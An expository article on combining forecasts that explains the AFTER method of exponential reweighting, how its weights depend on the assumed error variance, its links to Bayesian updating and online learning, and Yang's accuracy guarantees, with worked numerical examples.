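# Combining forecasts with exponential weights based on recent error: the AFTER method and the choice of error variance

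## Why combine forecasts, and why weight them by past error?

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. A central bank may run five models of next quarter's inflation, and a wind farm operator may buy power forecasts from three vendors. Both must decide how much weight to give each forecast. Aggregated forecast through exponential reweighting (AFTER), devised by the statistician Yuhong Yang around 2000, is one rule for setting those weights. It updates them after every new outcome, and a forecast's weight falls exponentially as its squared errors, divided by an estimate of the error variance, accumulate. Much of the method's behaviour depends on that estimate.

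The general idea is much older. According to Clemen (1989), *Combining forecasts*, Laplace worked out a formula for combining two estimates in the 1810s but gave it up as impracticable because it required knowing how the errors were distributed. The modern literature starts with John Bates and Clive Granger, who published *The Combination of Forecasts* in 1969. They observed that most statisticians and businessmen who have two forecasts of the same event try to find the better one and discard the other. They thought this unwise if the aim is a good forecast, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information. It may use variables that the other ignores, or it may assume a different relationship between the same variables. They conceded that when forecasts differ in the second way, combining them does not always improve on the best one. They tested combination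 on two forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that it could produce a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone.

### How averaging cancels errors

A candidate forecast is any of the available forecasts, whether a model or a person produced it. Its forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a forecast of 97 for an outcome of 100 has an error of 3. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors over a stated period, so one error of 4 counts as much as sixteen errors of 1. Bias is the long-run average error, so a forecaster whose forecasts are on average 2 too low has a bias of 2. Variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. In the long run, MSE equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so for an unbiased forecast it equals the variance.

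The combined forecast is a weighted sum of the candidate forecasts, and the number that multiplies each candidate is its combination weight. In AFTER the weights are never negative and add to one, so the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest candidates.

Suppose the outcome is 100 and the two candidates are 97 and 104. Their errors are 3 and −4, their average is 100.5, and the error of the average is only −0.5. Had the candidates been 97 and 94, the average would have missed by 4.5, which is worse than one candidate and better than the other. The gain therefore depends on how often the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, and correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, correlation $\rho$, and weights $w$ and $1-w$, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination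 puzzle*, give the variance of the combined error as

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

If both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.5 and each weight is one half, the three terms are 0.25 each and sum to 0.75. Averaging two equally good forecasts therefore gives an error variance a quarter lower than that of either forecast, without a better model or new data. The variance would be 0.5 if the errors were uncorrelated, and 1, which is no gain, if they were perfectly correlated.

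*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) points out that forecasters mostly rely on overlapping information and similar methods, so their errors seldom offset each other neatly. This limits how much averaging can help. If every pair of errors has correlation 0.5 and every error variance is 1, the average of $N$ candidates has error variance $0.5 + 0.5/N$. Two candidates achieve half of the possible reduction, three achieve two thirds, and the variance never falls below 0.5. This fits a 1978 finding by Libby and Blashfield, reported by Clemen, that most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first two or three forecasts. Averaging also does not remove a bias that all the candidates share.

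### The older ways of choosing weights

The simple average gives every candidate forecast the same weight, so it needs no record of past errors. It has done well for decades. It beat the individual methods in the M-competition, a contest of forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, with results published in 1982. It is still the benchmark for more complex ways of combining forecasts.

The simple average can do poorly when the candidates differ in quality. If the correlation stays at 0.5 but the second candidate has an error variance of 4, the simple average has an error variance of 1.75, compared with 1 for the first candidate alone. A forecaster could instead use only the candidate with the best past record, which is called selection. This works if the record identifies the right candidate, but Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, notes that combinations have frequently beaten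 the model that looked best beforehand.

Bates and Granger looked for something between these extremes. Their starting point was the set of weights that minimises the variance formula above, which with known variances and correlations can never do worse than the best single candidate. But those weights require an estimate of every correlation, and they can behave oddly. With variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, the formula assigns a weight of 1.33 to the better candidate and −0.33 to the worse one. So Bates and Granger also proposed to ignore the correlations and weight each candidate in inverse proportion to its past MSE. With $e_{i,t}$ for the error of candidate $i$ in period $t$, and sums over the most recent $\nu$ periods, the weight is

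$$w_i = \frac{1\big/\sum_t e_{i,t}^2}{\sum_j \left(1\big/\sum_t e_{j,t}^2\right)} .$$

Past MSEs of 1 and 4 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the errors are uncorrelated, these are the best possible weights, and the combined variance is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the same weights give a variance of 1.12, slightly above the better candidate's 1 but well below the simple average's 1.75. Ignoring correlation can therefore reduce accuracy, but in practice it has usually worked better than trying to account for it. Wang and colleagues describe follow-up studies from 1974 and 1983, covering more series and more candidates, in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that tried to use them, because forecasters could not estimate the correlations well enough.

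James Stock and Mark Watson later generalized this rule by raising each MSE to a power $k$ before inverting it. Setting $k=0$ gives every candidate the same weight, and $k=1$ gives the Bates and Granger rule. As $k$ grows, the weights approach selection of the single candidate with the lowest past MSE; in the example, $k=2$ already gives the better candidate a weight of 0.94. The practical problem is choosing how far to move from the simple average toward using only the past winner.

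### Why past accuracy is hard to use

Past accuracy is a noisy guide. If errors are normally distributed, the MSE measured over $n$ independent periods has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$ times its true value, or about 32% over 20 periods. Suppose one candidate has a true MSE of 1.0 and another, with independent errors, has 1.2. After 20 periods, the worse candidate will have the lower measured MSE about one time in three. After 200 periods, which is 50 years of quarterly data, this will still happen about one time in ten.

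Weights estimated from a noisy record are themselves noisy, which makes the combined forecast less accurate. Claeskens and colleagues show that, with two candidates, a random weight that is independent of the current forecasts raises the combined variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In the example with two equally good candidates and correlation 0.5, the variance of the difference is exactly 1. An estimated weight with mean one half and standard deviation 0.2 therefore raises the combined variance from 0.75 to 0.79, which is tolerable. Selection is the extreme case. When two candidates are equally good, picking the past winner amounts to using a weight that is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the variance of that weight is 0.25. This raises the variance to 1, the same as for either forecast alone, so the benefit of having two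 forecasts is lost.

Qian, Rolling and colleagues, in *Combining Forecasts for Universally Optimal Performance*, make the same criticism of selection in general, that noise in the evaluation period may determine which of several candidates ranks first. Estimated combination weights can also be unreliable. Kang (1986), in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts*, found them so unstable, both in simulations and in four well-known forecasters' predictions of American national output, that the combinations often did no better than a simple average or even some of the individual forecasts.

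More data would solve this if the candidates' relative performance stayed the same, but it often changes. Lee notes in *Combining Forecasts with Many Predictors* that one model commonly does well in some periods and other models in others. Economists call an abrupt change in the process behind the data a structural break. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that errors from before a break no longer support a valid set of weights.

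Suppose one forecast has an MSE of 1 for forty periods and then 4 for ten, while a rival's MSE stays at 2. Over all fifty periods the first forecast's MSE averages 1.6, so inverse-MSE weighting still favours it, with 0.56 of the weight. Using only the last ten periods correctly lowers that to 0.33, but an MSE measured over ten periods has a standard deviation of about 45% of its true value. Bates and Granger saw that the weights need to change over time, and their variants included using a limited window of recent errors and discounting older ones. Both methods help when conditions change but discard useful evidence when conditions are stable.

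Inverse-MSE weights also do not depend on the length of the record. Mean squared errors of 1 and 4 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2 whether they come from five periods or five hundred. This is sensible if the purpose is to let errors cancel, because the best mixture does not depend on the length of the record either. But if the purpose is mainly to do as well as the best candidate without knowing which one it is, the weights should start nearly equal and move towards the leader as evidence accumulates. Yang calls the first purpose combining for improvement and the second, which AFTER serves, combining for adaptation.

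### The normal density and the logarithm

To let weights reflect the amount of evidence, one needs a measure of how well a candidate's whole record agrees with what one would expect of it. The usual choice is the normal density, the bell curve. For an unbiased forecast whose errors have variance $v$, the density at an error of $e$ is

$$f(e) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2v}\right),$$

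where $\exp(x)$ means the number 2.718… raised to the power $x$. The density is the height of the curve at $e$, and it indicates how probable errors close to $e$ are relative to other errors. With $v=1$ it is 0.40 at an error of zero, 0.24 at an error of 1 and 0.054 at an error of 2.

The variance appears twice in the density. Inside the exponential, it sets the scale on which an error counts as large. It also appears in the factor in front, where a larger variance lowers the peak of the curve. Raising $v$ from 1 to 4 halves the density at zero to 0.20 but increases the density at an error of 3 from 0.004 to 0.065. A candidate with a large assumed variance therefore loses less weight after a large error and gains less after an accurate forecast.

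For a run of independent errors one multiplies the densities together, and the natural logarithm makes such products manageable. Written $\ln$, it undoes the exponential, so that $\ln(\exp(x)) = x$, and it turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the density is

$$\ln f(e) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln v - \frac{e^2}{2v}.$$

Over many periods the last term becomes the sum of squared errors divided by $2v$, so the probabilities depend on squared errors. If two candidates share $v=1$ and their squared errors sum to 20 and 26, their log densities differ by 3, and the first record is $\exp(3)$, or about 20, times as probable as the second. In Yang's theorems, the penalty for having many candidates depends on the logarithm of their number, which grows very slowly ($\ln 10$ is 2.3 and $\ln 1000$ is 6.9).

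### Where AFTER came from

Yang was at Iowa State University when he wrote the paper that introduced AFTER. The university's repository dates the preprint, Yang (2000), *Combining forecasting procedures*, to March 2000, and *Econometric Theory* published it as Yang (2004), *Combining Forecasting Procedures*. The paper cites related earlier work, including Volodya Vovk's "aggregating strategies" of 1990 and the weighted majority algorithm that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, in which a predictor loses a fixed fraction of its weight each time it errs. Yang had also been working on mixtures of statistical procedures for estimating densities and regressions, and AFTER extended that work to forecasts that arrive one period at a time.

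The first application of AFTER was published slightly before the theory. Forecasters commonly fit several ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past shocks, and then keep only one. In *Combining time series models for forecasting*, Hui Zou and Yang (2004) argued that this choice is often unstable and makes the forecasts needlessly variable, and they proposed using AFTER instead. In their simulations and real examples, AFTER forecast more accurately than selection in several settings. The method is still in use. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026), a paper on interest-rate risk, includes three versions of AFTER that differ only in the variance estimate.

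## How do past errors become weights?

AFTER starts by giving each candidate forecast a weight in the combination. Once an outcome is known, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the normal density evaluated at that candidate's latest error, then rescales the weights so that they add to one. A candidate gains or loses weight depending on whether its density is above or below the weighted average of all the candidates' densities.

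### The algorithm

A recent full statement of the procedure comes from He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, who use it to analyse neural networks that blend the outputs of several subnetworks. Outside that setting, the steps are these:

1. Choose starting weights that are positive and add to one. Without a reason to prefer any candidate, give each of the $N$ candidates a weight of $1/N$.
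2. Use the first few outcomes as a burn-in, to fit the models and to make a first estimate of the typical size of each candidate's errors. The weights do not change yet.
3. Multiply each candidate forecast by its weight and add the results. This is the combined forecast.
4. Observe the outcome and compute every candidate's error.
5. Multiply each weight by the density of that candidate's error, using the estimate of typical error size from before the outcome.
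6. Divide each result by the sum of all of them, so that the weights again add to one.
7. Bring the estimates of error size up to date, collect the next forecasts and return to step 3.

The length of the burn-in is a matter of judgement. Cheng, Wang and Yang (2018), in *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors*, note that some combination methods need about ten periods before they are reasonably accurate. Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, starts combining only in period 61 of his simulations and estimates variances from the last 24 or 60 errors. For normal errors, the standard deviation of a variance estimate from $n$ errors is $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the true variance, which is about 63% of it for five errors and 18% for sixty. A longer burn-in therefore allows a more precise estimate but leaves fewer periods in which to use the weights.

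The order of steps 5 and 7 matters because He and colleagues require everything that goes into a prediction to depend only on earlier outcomes and inputs already known. The same rule applies to the estimates of error size.

### The stepwise formula

Repeating these steps gives a formula for the weight in any period. Write $e_{i,r}$ for the error of candidate $i$ in period $r$, $\pi_i$ for its starting weight and $t_0$ for the first period of combination. In the general form that Cheng and colleagues give, the weight of candidate $i$ in period $t$ is

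$$
w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_i\prod_{r=t_0}^{t-1}\dfrac{1}{s_{i,r}}\,h\!\left(\dfrac{e_{i,r}}{s_{i,r}}\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\pi_k\prod_{r=t_0}^{t-1}\dfrac{1}{s_{k,r}}\,h\!\left(\dfrac{e_{k,r}}{s_{k,r}}\right)} .
$$

Here $h$ is an error density with mean zero and scale one, and $s_{i,r}$ estimates the scale of candidate $i$'s errors before the outcome of period $r$ is known. The symbol $\prod$ denotes the product of the terms for all the periods. The formula agrees with the step-by-step procedure because each rescaling divides every candidate's share by the same number, and these numbers cancel.

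The factor $1/s$ lowers the curve as it widens. Without it, a larger scale estimate would always increase a candidate's weight, because it would make every error smaller relative to the scale.

In the normal case $h$ is the standard bell curve and $s$ is a standard deviation, so $v=s^2$ is a variance. The constant $\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the same for everyone and cancels, which leaves

$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\pi_i\prod_{r=t_0}^{t-1}v_{i,r}^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{e_{i,r}^2}{2v_{i,r}}\right),
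$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after dividing by the sum over candidates". Cheng and colleagues call this version L2-AFTER, and set $s_{i,r}$ to the sample standard deviation of the candidate's errors up to the previous period. Other choices of $h$ suit errors with outliers.

When candidates have different variances, even identical errors can change the weights. Suppose A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 4, and their weights are equal. If both forecasts are exactly right, A's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.67, because A's curve is twice as high as B's at zero. If both miss by 2, A's weight falls to 0.31, because an error of that size is less likely under A's smaller variance. The weights stay equal if both miss by about 1.36.

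Multiplying hundreds of densities directly is impractical because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store. With a variance of 1, this happens after about 500 periods even for a candidate whose errors fit the curve perfectly. The file *R/AFTER1.R*, in the software package released by Qian and colleagues, adds logarithms instead. It subtracts the leader's total from every candidate's total before exponentiating, which keeps the numbers manageable without changing the weights. By default it holds the weights equal for the first five periods. It also sets a candidate's weight to zero when its total is more than 20 below the leader's, where its weight would be at most about two billionths of the leader's. The candidate can regain weight later because the code calculates the weights from the accumulated totals, not from the previous weights.

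This code's one departure from the stepwise formula is that it scores each error using a variance that already includes that error. The rolling variance in Zhao's simulations does the same. As a result, a candidate can keep much more weight after an unusually large error than it would under the stepwise formula. Suppose a candidate's first nine errors have a mean square of 1 and its tenth error is 4. With the variance estimated beforehand, the update multiplies the candidate's weight by $\exp(-8)$, or 0.0003. Including the new error raises the variance to 2.5 and the multiplier to 0.026, which is about 77 times as large.

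### Three periods by hand

For example, two candidates start with equal weights, and each has a fixed variance of 1. The outcomes are 10, 12 and 11. Candidate A forecasts 9, 13 and 10, so its errors are 1, −1 and 1. Candidate B forecasts 8, 13 and 11, so its errors are 2, −1 and 0.

The first combined forecast is 8.5. The outcome is 10, so A's weight is multiplied by $\exp(-1/2)=0.61$ and B's by $\exp(-4/2)=0.14$. The results are 0.303 and 0.068, and dividing by their sum gives A a weight of 0.82. In the second period both candidates make the same error, so both weights shrink by the same factor and rescaling returns them to their previous values. In the third period the combined forecast is 10.18. B makes no error, so only A's weight is multiplied by 0.61, and after rescaling A's weight is 0.73.

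| After period | A's error | B's error | B's total squared error minus A's | A's weight, variance 1 | A's weight, variance 4 | A's weight, inverse MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

There is a shortcut for two candidates with equal starting weights and a common fixed variance $v$. If $D$ is B's total squared error minus A's, then A's weight is

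$$
w_A=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-D/(2v)\right)} .
$$

After three periods the totals are 3 and 5, so $D=2$. For these same errors, the forecast with the smaller total gets a weight of 0.73 if the assumed variance is 1 and 0.56 if it is 4.

The combined forecast's squared errors add up to 3.9, compared with 3 for A, 5 for B and 3.5 for the simple average. Three periods are too few to judge accuracy in general, but they show how weights can shift late, since most of the weight had moved to A just before B's best forecast.

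With a fixed variance, the weights also depend on the units of measurement. If the forecaster recorded the same series in tenths, every squared error would be 100 times larger, and a variance of 1 would give A almost all the weight. The forecaster would have to raise the variance to 100 to restore the original weights. A variance estimated from the errors adjusts to the units automatically.

### The weights as probabilities

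The stepwise formula is also an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities with data. Suppose exactly one candidate is correct, meaning that each outcome is a random draw from a normal density with that candidate's forecast as its mean and that candidate's variance. The forecaster does not know which candidate is correct and gives candidate $i$ a prior probability of $\pi_i$. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior probability by the density of the observed data under that candidate, then divide by the sum of these products. The density of the whole run of outcomes is the product of the one-period densities, so the result is exactly the AFTER weight. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) presents the same update as the "Bayesian Algorithm", with the normalised weights as the posterior distribution, the probabilities after seeing the data.

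Under this assumption, A's weight of 0.73 is the probability that A is the correct candidate. The three outcomes are $\exp(1)$, or 2.7, times as probable under A as under B, which turns even odds into odds of 2.7 to 1. A forecaster who started A at 0.20 would now give it 0.40. The starting weights matter less as the record grows, because they enter the formula once while the product gains a new factor every period.

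The combined forecast is then the mean of the mixture of the candidates' densities, which is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. If the fourth-period forecasts are 12 from A and 14 from B, the mean is 12.54. He and colleagues also give the variance of such a mixture, which is the weighted average of the candidates' variances plus the weighted spread of their forecasts around the combined forecast. In this example, the variance is 1 plus 0.79, or 1.79. A range around the combined forecast would therefore have to allow for the disagreement between A and B as well as their individual errors.

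This interpretation requires estimating the variance before observing the outcome. Each factor in the product must be a density for the outcome that integrates to one. If the variance depends on the outcome, as it does in the R code, the factor is no longer a density. The weights may still be useful, but they are not posterior probabilities.

### Where AFTER parts from Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging also weights models by their posterior probabilities. It normally starts from fully specified models with unknown parameters. The analyst puts a prior on each model's parameters and averages the probability of the data over that prior. Qian and colleagues note that the method requires the models to be known, and that users often assume one of them generated the data.

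AFTER needs only the candidates' forecasts, so the forecaster need not know how a candidate works, even if its owner changes it every month. A candidate can even be another combination. In their work on the forecast combination puzzle, Qian and colleagues combine the original candidates by simple average, by AFTER and by linear regression, and then run AFTER on the three resulting forecasts. They call this multi-level AFTER. Setting up multi-level AFTER as Bayesian model averaging would be awkward, because a simple average of other people's forecasts is not a model of how the data arose.

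AFTER also differs from a full Bayesian analysis in how it handles the variance. A full Bayesian analysis would treat the variance as unknown and average over its plausible values, which makes large errors less surprising when the record is short. AFTER uses a single estimate as though it were correct. This is much simpler and works with any estimator, but if the estimate is too small, the weights will move too far after an ordinary error.

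Finally, neither AFTER nor Yang's risk bounds require any of the candidates to be true. This seems to be the most important difference for actual forecasting, where all the candidates are usually wrong to some degree. A weight of 0.73 then summarizes how well each candidate's forecasts and variance have fitted the outcomes so far, and is not the probability of anything. Qian and colleagues cite a proof by Lahiri and co-authors that, under mild conditions, AFTER tends in the long run to put all its weight on the best-performing candidate.

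The rule's Bayesian origin affects its behaviour even when the assumption that one candidate is correct fails. If the assumption held, moving all the weight to that candidate would be right. But suppose two candidates have independent errors, each with variance 1, so that equal weights would be best. With $v=1$, the logarithm of the ratio of their AFTER weights takes a random step each period, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. After 25 periods the logarithm has a standard deviation of 5, and about two times in three, one candidate will have more than 90% of the weight purely by luck. Combining for adaptation can therefore lose most of the benefit of averaging, because it concentrates weight on one candidate even when none is best.

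### The same rule in online learning

Computer scientists arrived at nearly the same rule without assuming anything about how the data arise. They work in online learning, which studies predictions made one at a time, with the outcome revealed after each. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991), Littlestone and Warmuth considered a learner who has reason to believe that one of a pool of algorithms will do well but does not know which. Combining for adaptation addresses the same problem. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) credits Vovk's 1990 paper with the first version of what the field now calls the exponentially weighted average forecaster, and lists Littlestone and Warmuth among those who developed it further.

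The update, as *MetaCURL* (2024) gives it, is in the present notation

$$
w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,t}\exp(-\eta\,\ell_{i,t})}{\sum_k w_{k,t}\exp(-\eta\,\ell_{k,t})},
$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is candidate $i$'s loss in period $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Now take the normal version of AFTER and give every candidate the same fixed variance $v$. The factor $v^{-1/2}$ cancels, and each weight changes by the factor $\exp(-e_{i,t}^2/(2v))$. If the loss is the squared error, the two updates are identical with

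$$
\eta=\frac{1}{2v}.
$$

A variance of 1 therefore corresponds to a learning rate of 0.5, and a variance of 4 to a learning rate of 0.125. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) observes that a larger learning rate makes the weights change faster, as a smaller variance did in the three-period example.

If the variances differ between candidates or change over time, AFTER no longer matches exponential weighting of squared errors at a single learning rate. However, it is still equivalent to exponential weighting if the loss is minus the logarithm of the density that a candidate gave to the outcome, and the learning rate is then exactly 1. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) uses the same loss and learning rate for a classification problem, where the weights are also a Bayesian posterior.

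The two fields choose the crucial number in different ways. A statistician using AFTER usually estimates $v$ from past errors. In online learning, a common approach is to choose $\eta$ so as to limit how far the combination can fall behind the best candidate in the worst case. For $N$ candidates, $T$ periods and a convex loss between 0 and $M$, *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* gives the theoretical optimum as

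$$
\eta^*=\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}} .
$$

With five candidates, 100 periods and squared errors that never exceed 9, the worst-case rule gives a learning rate of about 0.04, which corresponds to a variance of about 12.5. Errors no larger than 3 cannot have a variance above 9, and the actual variance might well be close to 1. In that case, the rule would learn about twelve times more slowly than AFTER with the correct variance. The worst-case rule is this cautious because it has to cover every possible sequence of outcomes, including any that an opponent might design to mislead the forecaster.

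A forecaster can also avoid committing to one learning rate. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which forecasts Singapore's economic growth, applies exponential weighting at several learning rates and then treats the resulting forecasts as candidates in a second round. Apart from the study's discounting of older errors, this amounts to running AFTER with several fixed variances and using the resulting forecasts' past errors to decide between them.

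### Differences and ratios

The last column of the three-period table shows Bates and Granger's inverse-MSE weights. In the first period, the inverse-MSE weight for A is 0.80, close to AFTER's 0.82 with a variance of 1. When A and B make the same error in the second period, AFTER's weight for A stays at 0.82, while the inverse-MSE weight drops to 0.71.

With a common fixed variance, AFTER's weights depend on the difference between the candidates' total squared errors, while inverse-MSE weights depend on the ratio. When both candidates make the same error, the difference stays at 3 but the ratio changes from 4:1 to 5:2. The two rules can therefore give very different weights. If both candidates had another 100 units of squared error, for final totals of 103 and 105, AFTER would still give A a weight of 0.73, but inverse-MSE weighting would give it 0.505.

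The opposite happens when a small advantage persists. If the candidates' MSEs are steady at 1.0 and 1.2, inverse-MSE weights stay at 0.545 and 0.455, whereas AFTER with a variance of 1 gives the better candidate 0.73 after 10 periods, 0.993 after 50 and more than 0.9999 after 100. No constant value of Stock and Watson's power $k$, which is also an option in the World Bank's *Forecast Combination*, can reproduce AFTER's weights, because the power would have to be about 5.5 after 10 periods and about 55 after 100.

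In AFTER, identical errors leave the relative weights of two forecasters unchanged, but a shock that shifts two different errors equally changes them. Zhao includes such shocks in his simulations because real forecasters all miss the same surprises. Suppose the errors would have been 1 for A and 2 for B, so their squares differ by 3. A shock that raises the outcome by 3 makes the errors 4 and 5, and the difference in squares grows to 9. An equal shock in the other direction makes them −2 and −1, so B gains weight instead. With a fixed variance, a turbulent period can therefore change the weights a lot for reasons that have little to do with skill.

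A single large miss shows the contrast most clearly. Suppose A and B each have a total squared error of 50 after 50 periods, and then A misses by 1 and B by 5. The inverse-MSE rule raises A's weight from 0.50 to 0.60. AFTER with a variance of 1 cuts B's weight from 0.50 to about six millionths. With a variance of 25, AFTER raises A's weight only to 0.62, almost the same as the inverse-MSE rule.

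## What do Yang's theorems guarantee?

AFTER can remove almost all of a candidate's weight after one large miss, so a forecaster needs some assurance that the combined forecast will not be much worse than the best candidate. Yang proved in 2004 that, under certain conditions, the combined forecast's expected squared error is at most a constant times the best candidate's, plus a penalty that shrinks as the record grows. If the best candidate improves with more data, the combined forecast improves at the same rate.

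Yang's theorems concern only the avoidable part of the error. Each outcome is $y_t = m_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $m_t$ is the conditional mean, the best forecast anyone could make from the information available beforehand, and $\varepsilon_t$ is unpredictable noise. A forecast's gap is its distance from $m_t$. If the noise has variance 1 and a forecast has an average squared gap of 0.1, its MSE is 1.1, but a better forecaster could remove only the 0.1.

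### The three terms of the bound

Later papers by Yang and his co-authors separate the penalty from two other sources of error. Cheng and colleagues state the bound in terms of densities. In each period AFTER implies a density for the coming outcome, namely the weighted average of the candidates' densities. Call this mixture $\hat q_t$ and the true density $q_t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(q_t\|\hat q_t)$ measures how far apart they are. It is the expected value of $\ln q_t(y_t) - \ln \hat q_t(y_t)$ when the outcome comes from the true density, and it is zero only if the two densities agree. Over $n$ periods,

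$$
\frac1n\sum_t E\,D(q_t\|\hat q_t)\;\le\;\min_i\left\{\frac{\ln(1/\pi_i)}{n}+\frac{c_1}{n}\sum_t E\frac{(m_t-\hat y_{i,t})^2}{s_t^2}+\frac{c_2}{n}\sum_t E\frac{(s_{i,t}-s_t)^2}{s_t^2}\right\},
$$

where $E$ denotes an expected value, $\hat y_{i,t}$ is candidate $i$'s forecast, $s_t$ is the true scale of the noise and $s_{i,t}$ is the candidate's estimate of it. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the shape of the noise and on how far the scale estimates can fall below the truth. For normal noise, the proof by Cheng and colleagues gives 2 and 4 if an estimate is never less than half the true scale. As that limit approaches the true scale, the constants approach 0.5 and 1.5.

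The term $\ln(1/\pi_i)/n$ is the part of the bound that comes from not knowing which candidate is best. With ten candidates, equal starting weights and 100 periods, it is $\ln(10)/100 = 0.023$. With a thousand candidates it would triple to 0.069, and if the best candidate had a starting weight of one half, it would be only 0.007. For comparison, with $c_1 = 0.5$, a candidate whose forecasts always miss the conditional mean by about 0.21 standard deviations also adds 0.023 to the bound.

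The middle term is the candidate's average squared gap, measured in units of the noise variance. The last term is the squared relative error of its scale estimates. Unlike the term for the starting weights, the scale term does not shrink automatically with time. A standard deviation that stays 10% too high or too low adds about 0.01 per period however long the record is. After 100 periods the total is about 1, compared with $\ln 10 = 2.3$ for the starting weights.

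The minimum applies to the sum of the three terms, so the candidate that sets the bound is not always the one with the most accurate forecasts. A slightly less accurate candidate can have a lower sum if its scale estimates are better.

### Why the penalty is only a logarithm

The proof relies on a cancellation. Let $f_{i,t}$ be candidate $i$'s density at the outcome of period $t$. By the stepwise formula, the mixture's density at that outcome is

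$$
\hat q_t(y_t)=\sum_i w_{i,t}\,f_{i,t}=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\, f_{i,1}f_{i,2}\cdots f_{i,t}}{\sum_i \pi_i\, f_{i,1}f_{i,2}\cdots f_{i,t-1}} .
$$

The numerator in one period is the denominator in the next. When we multiply the mixture densities for all $n$ periods together, everything cancels except the last numerator, because the first denominator is the sum of the starting weights, which is one:

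$$
\prod_{t=1}^{n}\hat q_t(y_t)=\sum_i \pi_i\prod_{t=1}^{n} f_{i,t}\;\ge\;\pi_j\prod_{t=1}^{n} f_{j,t}\quad\text{for every candidate } j .
$$

The inequality holds because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

$$
-\sum_t \ln \hat q_t(y_t)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{\pi_j}-\sum_t\ln f_{j,t}.
$$

So the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds candidate $j$'s by at most $\ln(1/\pi_j)$, whatever the outcomes are.

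We can check this with the three-period example from the previous section. With a variance of 1, the product of A's densities is 0.01417 and the product of B's is 0.00521, so their average is 0.00969. The mixture densities, computed one period at a time with the changing weights, are 0.148, 0.242 and 0.271, and their product is also 0.00969. The mixture's logarithmic loss is 0.38 higher than A's, which is within the limit of $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

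To reach the three-term bound, add $\sum_t \ln q_t(y_t)$ to both sides and take expected values. The left side becomes the mixture's total divergence from the truth, and the right side becomes $\ln(1/\pi_j)$ plus candidate $j$'s own. For normal densities, let $g$ be the candidate's gap in noise standard deviations and $r$ its scale estimate divided by the true scale. The divergence is then

$$
\ln r+\frac{1+g^2}{2r^2}-\frac12 .
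$$

With a correct scale ($r=1$) this is $g^2/2$, which gives the accuracy term. With a correct forecast ($g=0$) it is close to $(r-1)^2$ for small scale errors, which gives the scale term. This step requires each candidate's forecast and scale estimate to be fixed before the outcome is observed.

The same cancellation works from any later period, with the current weights replacing the starting weights. In the previous section, one miss of 5 reduced a candidate's weight to about six millionths. If that candidate is the best over the next 50 periods, the penalty for those periods is $\ln(1/0.000006)$, or about 12, which is 0.24 per period. With equal weights, it would have been 0.014 per period. The guarantee over the whole record still holds, but it may be much less useful to a forecaster who cares mainly about the recent past.

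The cancellation also does not depend on the normal curve, so it works for other kinds of outcome. Yu, Tang and Shi (2025) developed exponential reweighting for panel data, which contain repeated observations of the same subjects. The outcomes can follow any distribution in the exponential family, which includes common models for counts and yes-or-no events.

### From densities to point forecasts

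A good density does not guarantee a good point forecast, so a forecaster who has to report one number needs a bound on the gap of the combined forecast itself. Suppose one candidate has a weight of only 0.001 but forecasts 1,000 standard deviations too high, while all the others are perfect. The mixture's divergence from the truth is only about 0.001, but the combined forecast is one standard deviation too high.

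Cheng and colleagues exclude such cases with two conditions:

- Every candidate's gap must stay below a fixed number of noise scales, $\sqrt\tau$.
- Every scale estimate must stay between $\xi$ and $1/\xi$ times the true scale, for some fixed $\xi$ between 0 and 1.

The bound on densities needs only the lower limit on the scale estimates. To move on to point forecasts, Cheng and colleagues use a theorem from Yang's 2004 paper that limits the squared gap to a constant times the divergence. For normal noise, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simple version:

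$$
\frac{(m_t-\hat y_t)^2}{s_t^2}\;\le\;2\left(1+\frac{1}{\xi^2}+\tau\right)D(q_t\|\hat q_t),
$$

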